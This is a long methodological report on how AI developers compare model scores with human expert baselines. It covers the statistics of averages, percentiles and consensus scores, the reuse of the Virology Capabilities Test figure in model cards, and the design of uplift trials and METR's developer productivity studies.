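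*TasteVal* gave people and models the same amount of computing time, but an average human run cost $9,123, including wages, while an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282. For the cost of one human run, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. Jaffe and Sherburn expect that agents could do much better with an equal budget. The experts might also have done better with AI help or a team.

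A claim that a model can replace experts needs a comparison with experts working at their best and using what they know about their own workplace. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, even though two lead its index of general AI ability. Those models might well beat a contractor who had never worked at Epoch and had four hours for the task.

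Safety claims need a different approach, because giving the experts generous conditions can make a model look harmless, as can choosing strong experts. Doubling their time or adding a bonus could move a model from above the baseline to below it without making it any less dangerous. The developer should give the model its best conditions, since a determined attacker would try to do the same, and should choose the human conditions before seeing the model's score. It could also report human scores under both ordinary working conditions and the best conditions. If the model's score falls between the two, the claim that it is below expert level depends on how much time and help the experts had.

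## Calculating whether a model beats people

The same scores can put a model above or below the experts, even when nobody disputes who took the test or under what conditions. Suppose 12 experts answer the same 100 questions and average 36%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the average) of 15 points. A new model scores 44%. Whether it beats the experts can depend on which single number the developer chooses to represent them.

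### Four baselines from the same 12 people

| Human statistic | Formula | Result | A model at 44% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | sum of scores ÷ 12 | 36% | above |
| 80th percentile | average + 0.84 × standard deviation | about 49% | below |
| Expected best score | average + 1.63 × standard deviation | about 60% | well below |
| Consensus | depends on how the group combines its answers | could be 30% or 74% | above or below |

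The formulas for the 80th percentile and the best score assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution.

The average needs a confidence interval, because 12 other experts would have averaged something else. The formula is average ± t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of people and t is a multiplier that depends on n. The standard error, s/√n, is 15/√12, or 4.3 points. For 12 people t is 2.2, so the 95% interval runs from about 26.5% to 45.5%. Guides to benchmark statistics, such as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), use a multiplier of 1.96. That suits a test with hundreds of questions but makes the interval too narrow for a dozen people. The model's 44% falls inside the interval, so the model is not clearly better than the average expert.

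The model's score of 44% is not clearly below the experts' 80th percentile either. With only twelve experts, the spread of scores is uncertain, and the 95% interval for the 80th percentile runs from roughly 40% to 63%. The data therefore don't firmly support either "above the average expert" or "below the top fifth of experts". It would be more informative to say that the model would outscore about 7 in 10 such experts, based on where 44% falls on the bell curve.

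The best score also rises with the number of people tested, even if they are no more skilled. If experts average 36% with the same spread, the best of 3 would score about 49% on average, the best of 12 about 60% and the best of 50 about 70%. The top scorer was probably also somewhat lucky and would do a little worse on a second test. A report that uses the best score therefore has to include the number of people tested.

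A consensus score measures a group rather than a person, and developers can produce one in several ways. Suppose three experts each have a 36% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others. If the group is marked correct only when at least two members are right, it scores about 30%, less than each member would alone. If one correct member can always persuade the other two, it scores about 74%. Real discussions usually fall somewhere between, and real experts tend to miss the same questions, which narrows the range. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, the consensus score was 17 points above the 80th percentile. A report that gives a consensus score should state the size of each group and whether its members voted or talked.

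Discussion can also shape the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. The researchers compared proposals in pairs, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The paper kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. It estimates human agreement on these pairs at 77%, against 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for guessing. The 77% is a high baseline, since people would presumably agree less often on pairs they felt unsure about or had not discussed.

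### Runs, people and questions

If a developer runs a model ten times on the same test and its scores differ by only a point or two, the interval around its average will be narrow. That interval shows how consistent the model is, not how much experts differ from one another, so a report still needs a separate interval for the experts.

Ten runs of one model are not like ten people, because the runs all come from the same trained system. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated people's abilities from short descriptions. In one condition it gave the maximum rating every time, although it was set to vary its answers. *CogGym* (2026) found that the spread of repeated model answers ranged from 10% of the human spread for Claude Opus to 72% for GPT-5.2. Both studies concern judgments rather than test scores, but the same reasoning applies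 to tests. More runs make the model's average more precise, but learning more about experts requires testing more experts.

The questions are a sample too. A developer rarely cares about 100 particular questions; it wants to know how the model would do on all the similar ones that somebody might ask. Miller treats the test as a random draw from that larger pool, which gives a standard error for the model's score of

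√((D + A/K)/n)

where n is the number of questions, K is the number of runs, D is the variance in difficulty between questions and A is the average variance between the model's answers to the same question. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) In Miller's example the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, so D is 1/12 and A is 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points after one run and 3.2 points after ten. It never falls below 2.9 points, however many runs the developer pays for. Only more questions would reduce it further.

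In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the score on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and the score on the wider pool "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy has the wider interval. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the questions in GPQA Diamond without differing significantly on the wider pool. Safety decisions depend on the wider pool, because people who misuse a model will ask their own questions. Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE, but treating the 92 pairs as a random sample from a wider pool gives an interval of about 50% to 70%, so the model is probably worse than the researchers but may be no better than chance.

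Questions that come in groups provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench averages three questions per protocol, so its 156 questions may be equivalent to considerably fewer independent ones. Understated standard errors appear to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

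For a human average on the wider pool of questions, both sources of error count. If everyone answers the same questions, the standard error is

√(s²/P + D/Q)

with P people and Q questions, and D now the variance in how hard people find the questions. If the 100 questions in the worked example differ in difficulty by a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error rises from 4.3 to 5.3 points and the interval widens to roughly 25% to 47%.

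The 12 experts' 1,200 answers, 100 from each, are not independent observations, because one person's answers mostly reflect how good that person is. Treating them as independent gives an interval of about 33% to 39%, which makes the model, at 44%, seem clearly better than the experts. Medical researchers know this problem well because they often have several doctors read the same scans. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticizes a study that compared AI software with 11 radiologists on 50 cases. The study's statistical test treated more than 16,000 findings as independent, which probably overstated the significance of its results.

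### Comparing answers question by question

When the model and the experts answer the same questions, the developer can estimate the gap more precisely by pairing their scores than by comparing two separate averages. For each question, it subtracts the share of experts who were right from the model's score, then averages the differences. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. The standard error due to the questions is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √Q, where Q is the number of questions. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance due to the questions.

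Pairing by question may help less when comparing a model with people than when comparing two models. NIST found that the difficulty ratings GPQA Diamond's question writers gave were only weakly related to how hard 22 models found the questions, possibly because people and models struggle with different questions. Pairing also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few people. In the worked example, the model leads the average expert by 8 points, and the variation among the 12 experts alone gives that lead an interval of about −1.5 to 17.5 points. To account for variation in both people and questions, a developer can repeatedly resample both from its data and recalculate the lead each time. It can also fit a random-effects model, which estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows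 that the ordinary paired test is a special case of this approach.

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often have each person answer only some of the questions. This can reverse the result if the people get an easier mix than the model. For example, a model that answers 55% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones correctly is better at both than experts who get 50% and 20%. But if the full test is half easy and half hard, the model scores 40%, and if four-fifths of the questions the experts answered were easy, they score 44%. The same thing can happen if people are allowed to skip questions they find difficult. Developers can correct for this by scoring the model on the same mix of questions as the experts, which would give it 49% in this example.

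Assigning the questions at random removes this bias but makes individual scores unreliable. If 12 equally good experts each answered 10 random questions and had a 36% chance on every one, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 15 points from luck alone. That is the same spread as in the worked example, where it seemed to reflect differences in skill. The top scorer might get 60%, and a developer that used this score as its "best expert" baseline would be comparing its model with an expert who was only luckier than the rest. The group's average is still usable, and *Docs are ROCs* (2020) demonstrates one way to estimate it, using a breast cancer study in which every doctor had read a different set of mammograms. McCaslin and colleagues want model reports to disclose when people answered only a random subset or only questions in their own field.

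### TasteVal's best experts

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* compares models with the best expert attempt on each task. This baseline is less demanding than it sounds, because 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, an average of three attempts per task and a minimum of two. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or at about the 80th percentile, and the best of two is 0.56 above it. The comparison still favors the experts, because it sets their best attempt against each model's average over six runs per task.

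Their headline figure, 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, is a ratio of computing time:

ratio = GPU hours the best expert needed ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

The ratio compares how long each side took to reach the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40, not that its results were 2.3 times as good. Everyone ran one experiment at a time on a single GPU, so the ratio measures time saved on the same hardware and does not show that a company could manage with fewer GPUs.

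The figure for Opus 5.5 is partly indirect because this ratio doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the experts' best score. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the slightly older Opus 5.0, then convert the result using models they could measure against both Opus 5.0 and the experts. They average the ratios with a geometric mean, so a ratio of 4 on one task and 1/4 on another cancel out.

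The 95% interval around the 2.3 is wide mainly because there are few tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused the eighth) and the ratios often differ by orders of magnitude between them. To calculate the interval, Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the experts' results fixed. It therefore doesn't account for chance in which experts they recruited, although the experts' performance varied widely. *TasteVal* is good evidence that Opus 5.5 beat these experts, but it is less certain whether the model would beat the best of another 24, since the interval's lower limit is only 1.15.

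The ratio would be higher against the median expert. Jaffe and Sherburn plot the median human's progress but report ratios only against the best, so the numbers in this example are invented. After 40 hours on a task, the best expert has 100 points and the median expert has 70. The model reaches 70 points after 8 hours and 100 after about 17, so its ratio is about 2.3 against the best expert and 5 against the median one. Using the median could also change whether a weaker model counts as beating people. Opus 4.8 has a ratio of 0.84 against the best experts, and could well be ahead of the median ones.

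The choice of baseline has a fairly small effect on the date when models overtake people. The ratio for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). At that rate, a baseline twice as demanding would delay the date by only about three months.

### Which way the errors point

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a weak human baseline, such as one from rushed experts, can overstate a model's risk. The developer may then add safeguards too early, and biologists with legitimate questions will get unnecessary refusals. The developer can relax the safeguards after a better study.

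A best-expert or consensus baseline can cause the opposite error. The model at 44% is 16 points below the expected top score among the 12 experts, so a report could accurately state that it "does not reach the level of top experts", even though it would outscore most of them. If an ordinary expert's help is enough to cause serious harm, safeguards that start only when a model reaches the top score will come too late. For dangerous capabilities this is usually the worse mistake, because nobody can take back help that a model has already given.

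The choice of statistic for the model matters in the same way. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their standard with invented results in which a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, below the experts' average of 62%, but scores 68.8% on its best run. The average better indicates what an ordinary user will get, while the best run is more relevant to someone who can try many times and recognize a good answer, as a skilled attacker might.

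Developers also have to decide what to do when the result is unclear. In *TasteVal*, Claude Fable 5.1 has a ratio of 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but both intervals include 1. A company that acts only on a statistically clear lead would treat neither model as better than the experts, although both probably are.

Such a rule also means a developer could put off its safeguards by testing fewer experts. With 12 experts, a model has to score above 45.5% to be clearly better than their average, even ignoring the uncertainty in its own score. With 5 experts who have the same average and spread, it has to score almost 55%. The opposite rule would apply the safeguards unless the model is clearly worse than the average expert, which means scoring below 26.5% with 12 experts and below about 17% with 5. Under that rule, a developer that wants to show its model is safe has a reason to recruit more experts.

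## Human figures taken from earlier studies

Developers often compare a new model's score with a human score from an earlier study, called a reused baseline, instead of testing people again. Recruiting specialists is slow, and a developer may have only a few weeks before release. Reuse also makes models easier to compare. If each report used a new group of experts, a model's lead over them could grow simply because that group was weaker than the last.

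Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight benchmarks and compared the results with the expert scores already reported for them. Testing new experts on all eight would have been a far larger project. To put the benchmarks on one scale, he calculated

(model's score − experts' score) ÷ (1 − experts' score)

which gives 0 for a model level with the experts and 1 for a perfect score. The result depends heavily on the human figure. A model that scores 59% gets 0.47 if the experts scored 22%, but 0.32 if they scored 40%. Developers have used both of these human figures for versions of the same virology test.

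### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments, and its human score appears in more model reports than most. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average, wrote more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

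For the VCT human baseline, 36 virologists each answered only questions in their stated specialties. They could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts in the baselines for a group of biology tests with the same answer format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. The VCT virologists probably worked under the same rules.

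Strict scoring explains much of why the experts averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get credit on only 22% of five-statement questions. The answer key is also the consensus of a few virologists, so an expert who prefers a different fix can be marked wrong. The ban on asking colleagues also matters more here than it would on an exam. The SecureBio virologist who wrote the post recalls that troubleshooting during a PhD often meant asking several colleagues for advice.

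OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared it with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists (about 34 of the 36). This matched comparison is the stronger result because it accounts for some virologists getting harder questions than others. It supports the claim that o3 gave better written answers than almost all of these specialists working alone for up to half an hour, but not a claim about a virology lab, where people can consult one another.

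SecureBio could also apply the baseline to models that were already out. The first to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published the comparison. This is a good argument for reusing baselines, since testing new people for each model would have made it much harder to tell when models first passed the median virologist.

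### One right answer or all of them

Model reports have used several versions of the test. The table covers four reports: OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model.

| Model and date of report | Questions | What counted as correct | Human figure | Model's score |
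|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 350 | Choosing the one right answer | 40% (average) | 59% |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | Text-only questions | Not stated | 22.1% | 60% (API), 71% (web) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 322 | Selecting every true statement and no false ones | 22.1% (mean), 31% (80th percentile) | 56% |
| Beam, November 2026 | 107 text-only questions from a revised test | Selecting every true statement and no false ones | 21.1% | 52% |

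OpenAI's April 2025 model, o3, scored 59% on an easier version of the virology test than its September 2026 model took, so the newer model's lower score doesn't show that it is worse at virology. With five options, a guesser has a 20% chance of picking the one right answer in the easier version, but only about a 3% chance of picking the right combination of true statements in the harder one.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier format hid a difference between OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% on OpenAI's single-answer version. When SecureBio tested them in its recommended format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning that models had reached about the highest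 score it could measure. OpenAI did state that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

The virologists who averaged 22.1% had taken the harder version. Comparing o3's 59% on the easier version with their score would show a 37-point lead, but about 15 of those points would come from the easier format and other differences between the two versions. For o1, those differences would account for about 24 of the 37 points. Both models also beat the average virologist in the harder format, so the mismatch only exaggerates their lead, but it could make a weaker model appear to beat the virologists when it doesn't.

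OpenAI avoided that comparison by using a human average of 40%, but it did not say who the people were or which format they had taken. The higher figure would make sense if they had also taken the single-answer version. OpenAI used the same 40% again in its July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent.

Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the single-answer version but gave no human score. Reed and colleagues added one to Google's chart to show what readers were missing. The only published VCT baseline came from the harder, multiple-response format, so their chart compares people and the model on different versions of the test, as they acknowledge in the caption. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a human score and tested the model on the multiple-response format, so both scores come from the same version.

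xAI put the 22.1% from the harder format beside Grok 4's results and described the model as "superhuman" at identifying problems in wet-lab virology experiments. It did not state which format Grok 4 took. The scores suggest the easier one. Fifteen months later, Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on text-only questions in the harder format, and the best scored 56.4%, against 71% for the web version of Grok 4. The question sets differ, and web search may have helped Grok 4, so this is not proof. If xAI did use single answers, OpenAI's 40% would probably be a fairer baseline, and Grok 4's lead would shrink from between 38 and 49 points to between 20 and 31.

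"Superhuman" would be a strong word even if the formats matched, because 22.1% is an average and some virologists scored much higher. The claim also covered BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in biological protocols. The two versions of Grok 4 scored 47% and 44% on it, against 38.4% for human experts, so a few good experts may well have beaten both.

### The baseline in late 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI had switched to SecureBio's 322 questions and recommended format. It also reports the number of experts, 36, and their mean score. OpenAI's threshold for concern is the 80th percentile, which it estimates at 31% because the virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

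OpenAI's threshold looks inconsistent with SecureBio's ranking of models. SecureBio placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6% on the whole test, at the 75th percentile of virologists, but the threshold places a lower score, 30.8%, at the 78th. The two percentiles were probably calculated differently. SecureBio counted how many virologists the model beat on the questions each of them had answered. OpenAI ranked the virologists by their scores, even though each had answered different questions, and compared the result with a model's score on all 322 questions. A developer that reused only the number could easily miss this difference. The difference hardly matters for Astra, but it could decide whether a model scoring between 30% and 35% meets OpenAI's threshold.

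Reflection AI used a revised VCT, released in July 2026, with 279 questions. Beam scored 52% on the 107 that need no image, compared with 21.1% for experts. Reflection AI does not say how many experts there were, what conditions they worked under, or whether they took the revised test. The original test had 101 text-only questions, so at least six of the 107 must be new or rewritten. Unless someone tested experts on those questions, the 21.1% does not cover all 107.

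Reflection AI also reuses SecureBio's human figures for three related tests, but these are not all the same statistic. On the molecular biology test, for example, SecureBio reports that a score of 33% "exceeds" the median expert, so Beam's lead over the median is at least 15.5 points. On a test of advanced biology, the 14% figure exceeds the experts' mean rather than their median. Beam's lead on all four tests is large enough that these details probably don't affect whether it outscores the experts, but they would matter to anyone using the size of the lead to judge how dangerous the model is. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because its rating depends on what the model adds beyond comparable open-weight models rather than on whether it beats experts.

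### How a human figure goes out of date

A reused baseline is valid only while people and models take the same test. Benchmark creators remove or replace weak questions, and the VCT has shrunk from 350 questions in its early version to 322 and then 279. If the removed questions were easier for people than for models, the old human average will be too high for the new test. Creators who kept each expert's answers can recalculate the average on the remaining questions without testing anyone again, but they still need people to answer any new ones.

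Correcting the answer key causes a similar problem. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts' key. If it corrected the key to match the models on 10 of the 322 questions, a model's score could rise by up to 3 points the next time a developer ran the test. The human average would stay at 22.1% unless SecureBio also regraded the virologists' answers.

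Grading rules can favor either the model or the human experts. Some models refuse to answer questions about viruses, which the people tested presumably did not. OpenAI gives a second score for Astra, 63.11%, that counts refusals as correct, while Reflection AI counts them as wrong on the VCT. Both choices are reasonable, since the first gives an upper limit on what the model knows and the second shows what a user would get, but a reader comparing the two models' leads over the experts needs to know which rule was used for each. Reflection AI also found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the grading software treat correct selections as missing, so it removed the sign before grading.

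A model's tools also affect how it compares with humans. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model's VCT score as about 54% "without the Codex harness", the software that lets OpenAI's models use tools. Web access can be a particular problem once a test's answers are online. In April 2025, a version of o3 with web access and no refusal training scored 43% on the open-ended ProtocolQA test, making it the only model to beat the median scientist's 42%. By July, OpenAI had done more to exclude the effect of answers available online, and o3's score fell below the human median, which had not changed.

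The internet that the virologists used has also changed, and now contains many AI-written answers. SecureBio chose questions that non-experts could not answer by searching the web, but some may now be answerable that way. A new baseline would therefore measure something different, even with the same questions and equally good virologists. This is a reason to keep the old figure as well as collect a new one, since the old figure may be the best available record of what specialists could do with little help from AI.

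A human baseline can no longer show progress once a model outscores everyone in it, because any better model will also be at the 100th percentile. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. On SecureBio's advanced biology test, the only expert GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered just two questions. Readers given only the percentile would not know how little evidence that expert's score provides.

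### Repeating the details or citing them

McCaslin and colleagues want each model report to describe the people behind a human baseline, their results and their working conditions, and to explain how the human test differed from the model's, even when the figure comes from a published study. xAI gave only the two human averages and citations to the benchmark papers, so readers have to look up the rest.

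A developer might reasonably cite the earlier study without summarizing it. The original paper has room for details that would clutter a model report, and the people who wrote it know how the study was run. A developer's summary may introduce mistakes, and repeating it in every report adds length without adding evidence.

A citation can cover only the human side of the comparison. The virology paper describes how 36 people took the test, but not whether xAI gave Grok 4 single-answer questions several months later. Only the developer knows which format it used, and that detail is the most likely to make the comparison misleading. Readers who follow the citation may even wrongly assume that the developer used the recommended format. Citations also become less reliable when a test has several versions, as the VCT now does.

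A developer can explain an earlier human baseline in two sentences and cite the study for the rest. For the VCT, it could write that 36 virologists answered questions in their own specialties, with internet access but without AI, and averaged 22.1% when only fully correct answers counted. It could add that its model answered the 101 text-only questions in the same format, without web access, and that the human average also covers questions with images.

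When a developer changes a test substantially, the old human score is no longer a valid baseline, even if the report describes the changes. The developer then has to test people on the new version, as OpenAI did for its open-ended ProtocolQA.

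## What a report must say about an uplift trial's design

A developer can compare many models with one human baseline, but an uplift trial covers only the models its participants used. Testing another model requires new participants, so outsiders can rarely check a trial by rerunning it and must rely on the published description. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that model cards often leave out the basics: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

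Nine of the 16 studies those interviews covered were public, and four were under review. The practitioners did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties they heard about into nine challenges and matched each to the kind of validity it mainly threatens. A trial has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, internal validity if access to AI caused the difference between the arms, and external validity if the result would hold for other people, settings or models.

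| Challenge | Validity threatened | How specific to language models |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some of the ways to reach a goal | Construct | Slightly |
| AI is so widespread that a fair control condition is hard to define | Construct | Moderately |
| The people of most interest are hard to recruit | External | Slightly |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI, and that skill changes | Internal, external | Moderately |
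| The model changes during the trial | Construct, internal | Highly |
| The control arm gets help from AI, directly or through other people | Internal | Moderately |
| Participants know whether they have AI, which affects what they expect | Internal, external | Moderately |
| Secrecy keeps details out of reports | External | Slightly |
| Readers apply the result to later models and years | External | Slightly |

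For the challenges marked "slightly", remedies from other fields still mostly work. Those marked "moderately" are familiar in other fields, but the usual remedies fall short. Only the challenge of a changing model has little or no precedent elsewhere. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, and only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company, so the list may omit problems that arise mainly inside companies.

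### Who took part and who got the AI

Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial, so they recruit stand-ins such as students, and their report has to describe these participants in more detail than the word "novice" provides. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, by their own account, but some had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. In the Active Site trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants could have up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half came from biological fields. Readers told only that "novices" took part might assume they knew nothing about biology or AI, and conclude that anyone could do as well with the model's help.

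McCaslin and colleagues warn that practical constraints may lead organizations to test their own employees. An AI company's staff probably have more technical skill than many attackers, which could inflate the measured effect. People who already know each other may also share answers.

A report should also say how the researchers divided people between the arms. Otherwise, readers may credit the AI with a difference in ability or motivation that existed before the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, 47 participants with technical backgrounds each worked in only one arm, while another ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Alternating lets researchers compare each person with themselves, which is valuable in such a small group. But what a participant learns from the AI on one task may help with the next task without it, which makes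 the AI's effect look smaller than it is. Ten people are a small sample of novices however many questions they answer, so a report should give the number of people as well as the number of answers.

### What the control arm could use

Suppose 40% of participants succeed at a task with a new model. The table uses invented numbers to show how the result might change depending on the control arm.

| What the control arm has | Success in control arm | Risk ratio | What the trial measures |
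|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, with all AI blocked | 10% | 4 | What the model adds to websites, papers and videos |
| Today's internet, including AI answers in search results | 20% | 2 | What the model adds to an ordinary search engine |
| Internet and last year's model | 32% | 1.25 | What the new model adds to AI that people already have |

All three are sensible trials, but "internet only" could describe either of the first two. A reader who sees a ratio of 2 and assumes the control arm had no AI will think the model is half as helpful as it is.

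Researchers who want a control arm without AI have to exclude the AI-written answers in search results. *LLM Novice Uplift* told its control arm to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out. This relies on participants remembering the instruction. Hong and colleagues instead blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Neither method removes AI-written text from ordinary web pages.

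Some developers try to avoid the problem by defining the control condition by date, as Anthropic did in 2025 with the phrase "2023 level online resources", quoted by McCaslin and colleagues. Researchers can block chatbots and AI search, but participants will still find pages written since 2023, by people as well as by AI. The date is also ambiguous, because ChatGPT was already available in 2023. One developer might let the control arm use a chatbot from that year while another bans chatbots altogether, and both could describe their control condition in the same words. A report would be more informative if it listed what the researchers blocked instead of giving a year.

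Giving the control arm an earlier model is easier to enforce, since nobody has to do without AI, but the measured uplift then excludes whatever the earlier model already added. A trial can include both kinds of control, as Anthropic's April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview did with an internet-only arm and an arm with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Even a well-defined control arm can become contaminated if its members use AI in private. If a model raises success from 10% to 40%, and a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it with full benefit, the control arm's success rate becomes

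0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

The measured difference falls from 30 percentage points to 24, and the risk ratio falls from 4 to 2.5. Both also fall if people in the treatment arm pass on the AI's advice to people in the control arm. Drug trials have less of this problem because patients in the control group usually can't get the drug, while anyone in an uplift trial can open a chatbot at home.

The practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, scheduling the arms at different times, and offering an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. A report should describe such measures and say how many violations the researchers found. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasional AI use. It is better to give the result with and without rule-breakers than only to exclude them, because they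 may have been the most determined participants or the most stuck, and the arms would then no longer be comparable. Hong and colleagues reported both results and reached the same conclusions either way.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR's trials with software developers show how quickly a control condition can become hard to maintain. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

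Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their projects extremely well, so it is not good evidence about programmers in general.

Becker and colleagues published enough about their trial's design for readers to check some other explanations for the slowdown. The control condition banned generative AI but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. The researchers found 3 instances of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Developers also chose not to use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it. The cheating and the unused permission probably didn't cause the slowdown, since both would normally make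 the two conditions more alike.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

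Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers hold back, because those tasks are left out before the assignment happens. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 27% overall. If the developer holds back those four, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds for this reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, partly supports this view. It estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and the tasks they held back were presumably of that kind. But the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, so AI may have sped up some of the missing tasks less than they expected.

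After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were less likely to finish those in the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the hardest no-AI tasks, only the easier ones remain in the no-AI average, and AI looks less useful. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

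METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same task. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. METR's later pilot with a fixed research task gave the control group an older model, so nobody had to work without AI. Trials with novices usually assign the tasks, so participants can't withhold them, but these trials also need people who will go without AI, sometimes for weeks. Their reports should state how many people declined to take part or left for that reason.

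### The model, the training and the pay

An AI company can update a model during a trial without telling the researchers. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that what seemed to be the same model had started to refuse more requests. If an update reaches everyone at once, the trial still gives a fair comparison between the arms, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, people in the same arm have received different treatments. Developers testing their own models can prevent this by freezing the version. Outside researchers often can't, so they should at least report the versions and the dates of any changes. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it, so a headline about "novices with Claude Opus 4" would have been misleading.

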